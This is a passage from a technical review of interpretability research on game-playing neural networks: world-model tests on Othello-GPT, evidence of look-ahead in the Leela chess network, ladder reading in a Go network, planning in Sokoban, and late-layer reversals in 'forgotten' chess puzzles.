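The paper describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control. This fits the two strictest measures, but the average drop was only twice as large as in the control. In about two-thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. The trees probably miss some of these parts, because a pattern that encloses three discs involves five tiles, which is too many to check in full with four questions.

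Neurons that detect patterns are also weaker evidence for shortcuts than they may seem, because the rule for legal moves is itself equivalent to a list of local patterns, one for each line of discs that a move on a given tile could enclose. There are 960 such patterns across the 60 playable tiles, and a network that detected all of them would predict legal moves perfectly from a correct board. The rule about A4, by contrast, can be wrong even when its conditions hold. The case for heuristics is therefore stronger for how the network computes the board than for how it gets from the board to the legal moves.

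The network's top prediction is almost always legal, but *From States to Dynamics* found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This could happen because the network relies on an incomplete set of shortcut rules, or because it has a coherent model of the game but tracks the board less accurately as the game goes on.

### Different games that reach the same board

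In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that need only the network's predictions, not its activations. They argue that checking whether the predicted next move is legal is not enough to show that a network has learned the game. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always gives every column the same probability does not track the board at all, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

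The first test uses games that reach the same board through different sequences of moves. In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board, on which White can play only C4 or E6. A network that tracks the board should predict the same continuations after both openings.

The second test uses different boards with the same legal next moves. For example, White has the same three legal replies whether Black opens with C5 or D6. The next move therefore can't show whether the network distinguishes the two boards, but a longer continuation can. C6 followed by C7 is legal after C5, because Black's discs on C5 and C7 enclose the white disc on C6. It is illegal after D6, because C5 is empty.

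Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. They then calculate three scores:

- Compression precision is the share of boards for which the network accepts the same continuations after different routes. The researchers sample 30 continuations for each pair of games, and a single mismatch counts as a failure.
- Distinction recall is the share of continuations legal on only one of two boards that the network also accepts on that board alone.
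- Distinction precision is the share of continuations the network accepts on only one board that really are legal only there.

They applied these tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
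| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The paper's abstract says that, in every domain studied, these tests reveal much less coherent world models than earlier tests suggested. That is true of the model trained on championship games, but the model trained on random games, which most of the probing and editing studies use, passes the tests almost perfectly.

The championship version scored zero partly because the test is strict. A move with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a mismatch. Treating the two routes differently could also help a network predict human moves, since the order of moves may reveal something about the players.

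Another experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether the moves are legal. As the network played, the researchers sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. With 1% of moves replaced, the championship version completed only 66% of its games without an illegal move. At that rate, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement, so the network legally completed only about a quarter of those with a replacement. With 10% of moves replaced, it legally completed 5% of its games. The version trained on random games legally completed at least 96% at every rate tested, even when the replacement was the legal move it gave the lowest probability.

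Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Those trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, but their compression scores were 0.10 or lower. A network trained on random walks scored 0.50 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that networks recover the structure of the world only as far as their training data require. Random games probably require networks to recover more of it because they include bad moves and odd positions that experts avoid. The amount of data may matter too, since the random games and random walks were also the largest data sets. But ten times as many near-shortest routes did not improve compression, so more data of the same kind is not always enough.

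A network that passes these tests gives nearly the same answers whichever sequence of moves led to a position, but it could still be using local rules.

### Learning a new task from few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how networks generalize when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained an Othello network further on 100 labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same network each time.

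Suppose the game C5, C6, D6 has the label 1. A network that organizes games by their boards should also predict 1 for D6, C6, C5. For two different boards the labels are unrelated, so over many repetitions the predictions should agree only about half the time. This gives two measures:

R-IB = probability of the same prediction for two games with the same board

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two games with different boards

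R-IB and D-IB measure inductive bias (IB), a network's tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. R stands for respecting the state of the game and D for distinguishing it. The researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that always predicted 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail completely on D-IB.

A transformer trained on Othello predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.703 for R-IB and 0.624 for D-IB. The same design scored 0.708 for R-IB and 0.843 for D-IB when it learned the new tasks from random starting weights. For the other four designs tested, training on Othello raised R-IB and lowered D-IB.

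Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. The boards after C5 and D6, for example, would be in the same group. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. The transformer was therefore more likely to give two boards the same label if they allowed the same moves, and the other designs showed the same tendency. The researchers also trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted board often contained errors but still had the correct set of legal moves.

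This suggests the networks learn as much of the board as they need to predict the next move. But boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, which could explain at least some of the gap. A fairer comparison would use pairs of boards that differ in the same number of tiles.

Random labels are also a hard test even for a network that represents the board perfectly. If activations represent the board as a sum of directions, two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations. After seeing only 100 examples, the network would tend to give both boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB.

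Training on Othello helped with new tasks that depend on the board in a more regular way. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% at predicting which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% at predicting whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half. The network can therefore reuse what it learned about the board, although it doesn't automatically organize every new task around that knowledge.

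### One list of moves, two boards

In standard Othello, a list of moves determines the board. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once, so the moves alone no longer always determined it. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and rule for legal moves as standard Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line. If White encloses black discs on B1, C1 and D1, all three turn white in standard Othello, but C1 stays black in NoMidFlip. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

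Probes fitted to the variant recovered the tiles where its board differs from the standard one, though less accurately as games went on. They could not have done so if the network had kept only the standard board. The directions for the two games differed most on the tiles where the boards were most likely to conflict. The network apparently shares most of its representation between the games and adds separate information where the boards differ.

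Chawla and colleagues traced how the network then chooses between the games. Neurons in the fourth layer produce a signal for the tiles where the two boards differ, and almost none for other tiles. An attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on. The researchers intervened on these parts in games that were still legal under both sets of rules, and measured how the network split its probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. Without an intervention, the standard Othello moves got 48%. Pushing the activations towards standard Othello raised this to 68%, and pushing towards the variant lowered it to 1%. Intervening on a different attention head in the same layer had no effect.

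This is evidence against a separate set of shortcuts for each game. The shared part could still contain shortcuts, because most local rules about flipping discs are correct in both games.

The network also doesn't always keep both boards. In the variant where enclosed discs disappear, random games very rarely stay legal under standard rules. Chawla and colleagues expect at most about one of 20 million such training games to do so beyond move 12. On longer lists of moves that are legal in both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The network mostly dropped the variant's board when training almost never required it to keep both. All of these results come from networks trained only once.

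### Can a world model consist of local rules?

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the term for any internal representation from which the state of the game can be reconstructed. By this definition, Othello-GPT has a world model even if it computes the board with rules of thumb.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also look at a network's internals to judge whether it has a world model. They point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to call this table a model of the game. They accept that Othello-GPT combines a world model with "brittle heuristics", and conclude that in such cases the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

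In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that networks can use simple heuristics alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. They distinguish keeping track of the state of the world from finding a compact principle that connects many facts. Othello-GPT's internal board is good evidence that the network keeps track of the state. The rule about A4 suggests that it has not found a compact principle for flipping discs, or at least does not rely on one alone.

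*Agentic Large Language Models* sets a higher standard, requiring a world model in the strong sense to be coherent, affect the output and support generalization to new situations. Its example is an Othello network trained on enough random games. The 2024 tests and the successful edits are evidence that the network meets the first two requirements, but the experiments with random labels leave the third in doubt.

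Whatever the definition, researchers could test the two views by looking at the network's mistakes. They could use the rule about A4, and others like it, to find legal games in which the rules give the wrong board, and compare these with games of the same length in which the rules are right. If the network depends on the rules, its illegal predictions should be concentrated in the first group, and correcting the activations of the neurons responsible should remove many of them. If it has a coherent model, or if later layers reliably correct the rules' errors, it should make illegal predictions at similar rates in both groups.

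Another test would be to rebuild the network using only decision trees that encode the rules found in it. If the rebuilt version made the same predictions as the original, including the same mistakes on unusual boards, the rules would fully account for how the original predicts moves. The existing trees are far from this, since they describe fewer than half of the neurons in the sixth layer well. If the rebuilt version handled ordinary games but failed on unusual boards that the original got right, the original would have to contain something more general than the rules found so far.

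## Checking a claim that the network looks ahead

Predicting legal moves in Othello requires only the present board, but a good chess move often depends on what happens several moves later. Leela's policy network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any search. It might do this by looking ahead within a single pass, or by recognizing patterns that usually lead to a win. For example, a network can recognize a knight fork from the arrangement of the pieces without computing the moves that follow.

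### A prediction about particular squares

The claim that a network plans is too vague to test, but an engine's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, can make it specific. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, disrupting information about that move should make the knight move less likely.

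Leela's policy head scores each move using the final activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network stores future moves in a similar way. So they predicted that activations on h4, the target square of a later move in the engine's line, would affect the knight move to g6, even though h4 plays no part in that move. Researchers can use the engine's line to choose the square before they look at the activations, but if the line contains a mistake, they may test the wrong square.

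### Selecting puzzles and altering the board

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which come from human games and have only one winning first move. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
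- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. If several replies were plausible, there would be no single third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Most of the others were too easy, because the weak network could solve them.

Activation patching also requires an altered version of each position. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. It kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it. It also rejected changes that made the player's position much better, since these often just created a more attractive move. From the rest, it picked the change that least affected the weak network's move probabilities.

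The weak network helps exclude obvious changes. An enemy pawn that attacks g6 would make the knight move worse for a simple reason, so patching would reveal little about look-ahead. A change that affects only the stronger network's output is more likely to matter because of later moves. The researchers chose their cutoffs by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on the results.

### Patching one square at a time

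The researchers patched each square in each layer separately and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, which for a probability p are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a drop of this size would change it to

p = e^(−1.88) / (1 + e^(−1.88)) ≈ 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 13%

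The same drop would take a probability of 80% down to 38%.

For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. This effect averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets a square chosen in advance against whichever of the 61 had the largest effect.

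The order in which the squares became important also fits look-ahead. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, since the two inputs differ only there. The third move's target square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in the late layers. In the example, the most important square changed from h6, the altered square, to h4 and then to g6.

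However, a move can lose probability either because its own score falls or because another move's score rises. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the patching and found an example of the second effect. In the last layer, other squares suddenly became more important, and these were usually the target squares of the moves Leela preferred on the altered boards. Patching h4 might similarly raise the score of playing the rook there immediately. It therefore matters whether information travels from h4 to g6.

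### Following the information between squares

Leela has 360 attention heads, and each has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that set how much information every square receives from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

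The researchers then set that single entry to zero. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. Where the drop from removing the single entry was this large, the network evidently uses information that passes from the future square to the present one. In most puzzles the drop was smaller, so the network must often use other routes or not need this information.

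Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. In the example, rook heads could connect h4 with the squares a rook there would attack.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still process the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so there was more to work out after the third. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect, so the result depends on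 both the piece and the square. These heads probably have simpler uses too, and the researchers don't claim they exist only for look-ahead.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It compares the activations h(t) on the first move's target square with the activations h(y) on every square y:

score(y) = U h(y) · V h(t) + c

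The probe learns two matrices, U and V, which each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and c is a constant. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. Attention heads match squares in much the same way, and the researchers modelled the probe on one of them, L12H12.

After layer 12, the probe was right on 92% of the puzzles held back from training. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was right only 15% of the time, so the probe could not have computed the answer by itself.

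An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, though. A better one would be a small model trained to predict the third move from the board and the first move. The puzzle selection partly substitutes for this baseline. The weak network assigned the third move a probability of at most 10% even when given the position just before it, so simple rules of the kind that network uses rarely find the move. But unlike the probe, the weak network was not trained on these puzzles, and a small model that was might do better.

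### How the selection narrows the claim

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves because they needed to know which line to look for. When Leela chooses a wrong move, it may have looked ahead along one of many wrong lines, or not looked ahead at all. The results therefore cannot show how often look-ahead fails or how often Leela plays well without it. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same tests to some puzzles that Leela answers wrongly.

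The selection also favors sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece the player has just offered. The share was 47% in the original collection. When the researchers analysed same-square and different-square puzzles separately, most effects were in the same direction but much weaker in the different-square puzzles. In those puzzles, the pattern for L12H12 also changed, and removing the entry between the third and first moves had less effect than removing all the others.

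Using the weak network as a filter has another drawback. If Leela solves a position and the weak network does not, the position must require something that only Leela has. That could be look-ahead, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could also have learned many more patterns.

The evidence supports look-ahead only in difficult tactical positions that Leela solves, where the opponent's reply is predictable and usually captures a sacrificed piece. In these positions, Leela's choice of move depends on information about where its following move will land. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

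### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, then extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most groups, but the size of the effect depended on how the line ended.

| How the last three moves of the line land | Effect of patching the final square |
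|---|---|
| The opponent moves to the square the player has just used, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The player moves to the square the opponent has just used | Weak |

Third moves followed the same order, and seventh moves partly did. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. However, the rule came from the same puzzles that support it, and L12H12 did not follow it in every group.

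The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching that move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe located the square only slightly better than it did on an untrained network. Cruz says the network considers moves "up to seven moves ahead", but this count includes the opponent's replies and the move the network is about to play.

Different types of puzzle also depend on different heads. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the first move went to, especially if the line ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more important in longer lines without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, no single head had a strong effect.

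Probes could accurately locate the target squares of the opponent's moves, but patching those squares had no clear effect unless the player also used them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies may be too obvious to matter much, or that disrupting the best reply does not make the player's first move look worse.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted a clear continuation after both. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met these and Cruz's other conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

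This suggests that the network looks ahead along both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one move automatically raises the probability of the other. L12H12 seemed to move information within each line but not between the lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in a newer Leela network, using a method related to sparse autoencoders to break the network down into features. The sets of 100 features with the most influence on the two top moves overlapped by only 7% on average. The network may therefore evaluate the moves largely in parallel and compare them only when the policy head turns their scores into probabilities.

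Cruz acknowledges that these tests cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Suppose Leela has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a rook can reach h4. It would then need information from h4 to choose the knight move, just as a planner would, even if it never represented the position after the capture. Testing unfamiliar positions could help, and Cruz suggests trying chess with slightly different rules. If the square that mattered to Leela's choice still matched the engine's line on boards unlike any in training, memorized combinations would be a less likely explanation.

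### How a Go network reads ladders

A ladder in Go is a long forced sequence that researchers can calculate exactly and generate in any number. The attacker leaves a group of stones with only one adjacent empty point. The defender extends the group so that it has two, the attacker fills one of them, and the chase continues diagonally across the board. At the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. If one of the defender's stones already lies on the path, the group can reach it and escape. This stone, called a ladder breaker, can determine whether a move on the far side of the board is good.

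In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied ladders in Leela Zero, an open-source Go network. KataGo was less suitable because its input includes information about ladders. Du made 50 pairs of boards with the same ladder, one with a breaker and one without. The average log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 (39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one, so the network evidently distinguishes the two cases.

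Du then patched activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the boards without one, and measured how much of this difference they accounted for:

effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

Each layer of the network has 256 channels, each a grid with one activation per point on the board. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. This lowered the log probability to −0.925 − 0.799 × 2.45 ≈ −2.88, or a probability of about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%.

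Channel 118 apparently signals a stone in a certain place rather than whether a ladder works, and other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations stayed almost the same, although the network's preferred moves changed completely. Patching could not have revealed this, because every board in the 50 pairs contained a ladder. A similar check for Leela would be to see what L12H12 does in ordinary positions with no winning combination.

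The network was also much worse at judging ladders that had already run for longer or shorter than usual, so Du used only two starting lengths. A program that followed the chase step by step would not have this problem. Du thinks this is because players rarely play ladders out, so long ones are rare in the training games. The network also has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run. Both findings suggest that it has learned to recognize common ladders rather than to play out ladders in general.

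### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have a more detailed account of planning in Sokoban, a one-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search. The researchers found that certain channels each stand for a direction, and that high activation at a location means a box there will later be pushed in that direction. The network extends the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and places negative values at obstacles.

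Even the box directions are not a complete plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that they do not show the order in which the player will move the boxes or how the player will walk from one to the next. Separate probes could predict the player's directions and the next box, but the probe for box directions had the strongest causal effect on what the network did.

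Sokoban networks of this kind run repeatedly and carry information from one step to the next, so researchers can test them with extra steps, which is impossible with a single pass through Leela. Giving the network six extra steps changed 6.9% of all levels from failed to solved and 2.2% from solved to failed. Sokoban also has no opponent, so a plan does not have to allow for replies. In chess, Jenner and colleagues showed that future squares matter, but could not show how Leela works out which squares those are.

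## When a confirmed mechanism does not decide the move

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only on puzzles that Leela solves, so the mechanism they found always accompanied the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found puzzles in which Leela's earlier layers favor the winning move but its final output does not. Their November 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeats the look-ahead tests on such puzzles and investigates why the final output favors another move.

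### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and Leela's policy head turns the final total into move probabilities. Researchers can also apply the policy head to the total after an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) explains this as treating an intermediate result as if it were final. Suppose three layers add 3, 1 and −4 to the score of a sacrifice, and 1, 1 and 2 to the score of a quiet move. The sacrifice leads 4 to 2 after the second layer, but the quiet move leads 4 to 0 after the third.

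Leela also rescales the total after each addition, so the policy head can't use an intermediate total directly. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the contributions of all later layers to zero and kept the rescaling. Unlike a probe, this method adds no trained parts that could compute the answer themselves. Some other versions of the lens are trained to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide any differences between the layers.

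To check that the readings from the 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) were meaningful, the researchers used them to choose moves in chess games. Each pair of readings met in 400 games, with each side playing its reading's top move.

| Reading taken after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
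| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The rating rose at every layer, slowly in the middle and steeply at the end. The last layer alone added 598 points, so the full network should score about 97% against the reading from layer 13. Meaningless readings would not improve so steadily, so the ratings show that the readings contain useful information about chess. They do not show that the network settles on a move at each layer, because no later layer receives the probabilities in these readings.

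### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They searched the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues and likewise used a weak network to exclude easy ones. They also required that Leela give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so that it could finish the combination once it had begun. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A similar selection of puzzles that Leela solves contained 23,601.

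In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Stockfish rates Black 4.87 pawns behind after the queen goes to c8. In another puzzle, the network's probability for a winning rook sacrifice fell from 88.0% at layer 10 to 12.1% in the final output. The move with the highest final probability was a rook move that Stockfish rates as about equal.

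An early layer can rank the right move first without having computed that it wins. In the first example, layer 0 gave 98% of its probability to four queen captures, only one of which wins. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a crude bias toward such moves would often pick the right one by luck. The top-ranked move also changes between layers, and the winning move was still first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the puzzles (44%).

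### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The look-ahead tests help show whether the network did more than favor captures. Sandmann and colleagues patched the target square of the third move in the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test. They counted look-ahead as present if this patch lowered the log odds of the winning move by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. 85.9% of the puzzles met this criterion.

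Removing the single entry between the third and first moves' target squares in attention head L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in solved ones. In 61.6% of cases, removing this entry had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

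These results show that information about later moves is present and affects the winning move's probability, but not that the winning move reached the top because of it. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was on top at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 entry displaced the move from the top in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for removing all the other entries. L13H3, one of the further look-ahead heads Cruz had identified, partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. Removing the entry from both heads displaced the move in 44.4% of the puzzles, compared with 7.5% for a control.

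The true share could be higher, because the information may also travel by other routes. But for more than half of these puzzles, the test does not show that the winning move needed look-ahead to become the top move. The revision's statement that Leela "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is therefore better supported for some forgotten puzzles than for the whole set.

The mechanism could also be pattern matching rather than planning. *Evidence Against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this about the original results. If that is right, a forgotten puzzle is a conflict between two kinds of pattern rather than between calculation and habit. The mechanism would still be active without deciding the move.

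A correct account of a mechanism can still lead to a wrong prediction of behaviour. Lin and colleagues traced the knight sacrifice on g6 through a newer Leela network and found features that carry information about the rook's threat on h4 back to g6. Such a trace can be correct for that puzzle without showing whether a similar threat will determine the move in another. In most of the forgotten puzzles, Leela failed to play the winning move even though its look-ahead was working.

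This error was visible because the solutions were known. Without them, a researcher would see only that the network favored one move at layer 12 and another at the end, and would naturally assume the later choice was better, since the last layer adds about 600 Elo points.

### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers favor safe moves, which protect the player's king and pieces and avoid giving up material. They call this a "safety prior", which is unrelated to AI safety.

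They measured the preference with Stockfish 8's hand-written terms. For a concept c, such as king safety, each legal move m changes the score by Δc(m). The preference of a layer is the average change, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer's reading gives each move:

preference = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 75% and the quiet move 25% has a king-safety preference of 0.75 × (−40) + 0.25 × 20 = −25. If the probabilities are reversed, the preference is +5. This preference measures how the favored moves change the position, whereas a probe measures what information the activations contain.

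On 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favored moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the late layers also choose much better moves overall, and cautious moves are often correct.

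### Steering against caution

A stronger test is to reduce the preference and see whether the winning moves return. For each concept and layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in each activation would affect the final output's preference. They averaged the results over 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares to get one direction v, scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations h on every square to

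h′ = h + α · s · v

where s is the average size of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the concept. None of the positions used to calculate v came from the puzzle sets.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 general puzzles. For each of 200 random splits, they chose the intervention's strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Interventions along random directions helped much less.

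With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, after the researchers removed 53 puzzles that were in both collections. They had not used the forgotten set to choose α, so tuning does not explain this result.

However, steering did more than bring back discarded answers, because the steered model also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles whose solution no layer had found. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a general push towards captures and checks might raise the score even if caution was not the original problem.

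Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves. Concepts that separated these moves better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (correlation 0.45). Three of the four safety-related concepts recovered clearly more puzzles than this correlation would predict, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, recovered only slightly more. The type of move therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

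Steering at layer 2 to increase the preference for exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The winning move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in its log odds arose in the last layer. The steering therefore apparently worked mainly by weakening the late reversal, not by helping the network find the solution.

Another useful test would be to steer the network in positions where a tempting sacrifice fails. If steering made it play these bad sacrifices, the improvement on puzzles would partly reflect a greater tendency to sacrifice, whether or not the sacrifice works.

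### Leela's own search as a reference

Leela's policy network is trained to match its search, not to solve puzzles. If the search also avoided the winning moves, the network's final output could miss the win and still match its training target. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data.

The table compares the search with the readings from the last two layers. The loss is the policy part of the training formula, and lower is better.

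| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits on the winning move, average | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the winning move at layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability in the final output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Loss at layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Loss of the final output | 2.223 | 0.523 |

In forgotten puzzles, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the training objective would have rewarded the network for playing it. This rules out the objective as the source of the error. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the last layer moved the network further from its training target.

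The search can correct the policy network because the value head rates the position much higher once the winning move has been played. In the forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the player's winning chance rose from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it. The training search examines every possible first move at least once, so it reaches that position even if the policy network gives the winning move a low probability.

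The search can also be wrong about which move wins. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the search favored a move other than the puzzle's solution, and Stockfish confirmed that the solution was correct in all 49. The search is the right reference for the move the network would have been trained to prefer, while the puzzle solutions and Stockfish are the reference for the best move.

During play, search corrects most of the errors. Leela found the winning move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searched eight positions, and in 99.1% when it searched 2,048. When the researchers replaced the policy with the reading from layer 13, the figures were 75.3% and 99.3%. The last layer therefore makes Leela search more positions to find these wins, but rarely prevents it from finding them.

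### Why training might leave the error in place

Even if the training objective favors the right answer to every puzzle, the trained network can still get some wrong. Training minimizes the average loss over positions from self-play, which Sandmann and colleagues think most likely never included these puzzles. A last layer that makes play more cautious could therefore lower the average loss and still lead to worse moves in unusual positions. In the two puzzle sets, for example, the average loss over all puzzles falls from 1.21 at layer 13 to 0.98 in the final output, even though it rises for the forgotten puzzles.

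Caution may be only part of the explanation. The final output replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, but in the rest it chose another forcing move. In one case, it passed up a queen sacrifice that forces mate and gave 63.7% to a queen capture on a7, which Stockfish rates as losing. A preference for material would describe that choice at least as well as a preference for safety. Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and the researchers have not identified how the late layers implement the preference.

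They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one. All these networks rescale their running totals after each addition, so the reversals might depend on that design. Researchers have reported similar late reversals in language models, but it is unknown whether the causes are the same.

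## Scoring automatically found features against the board

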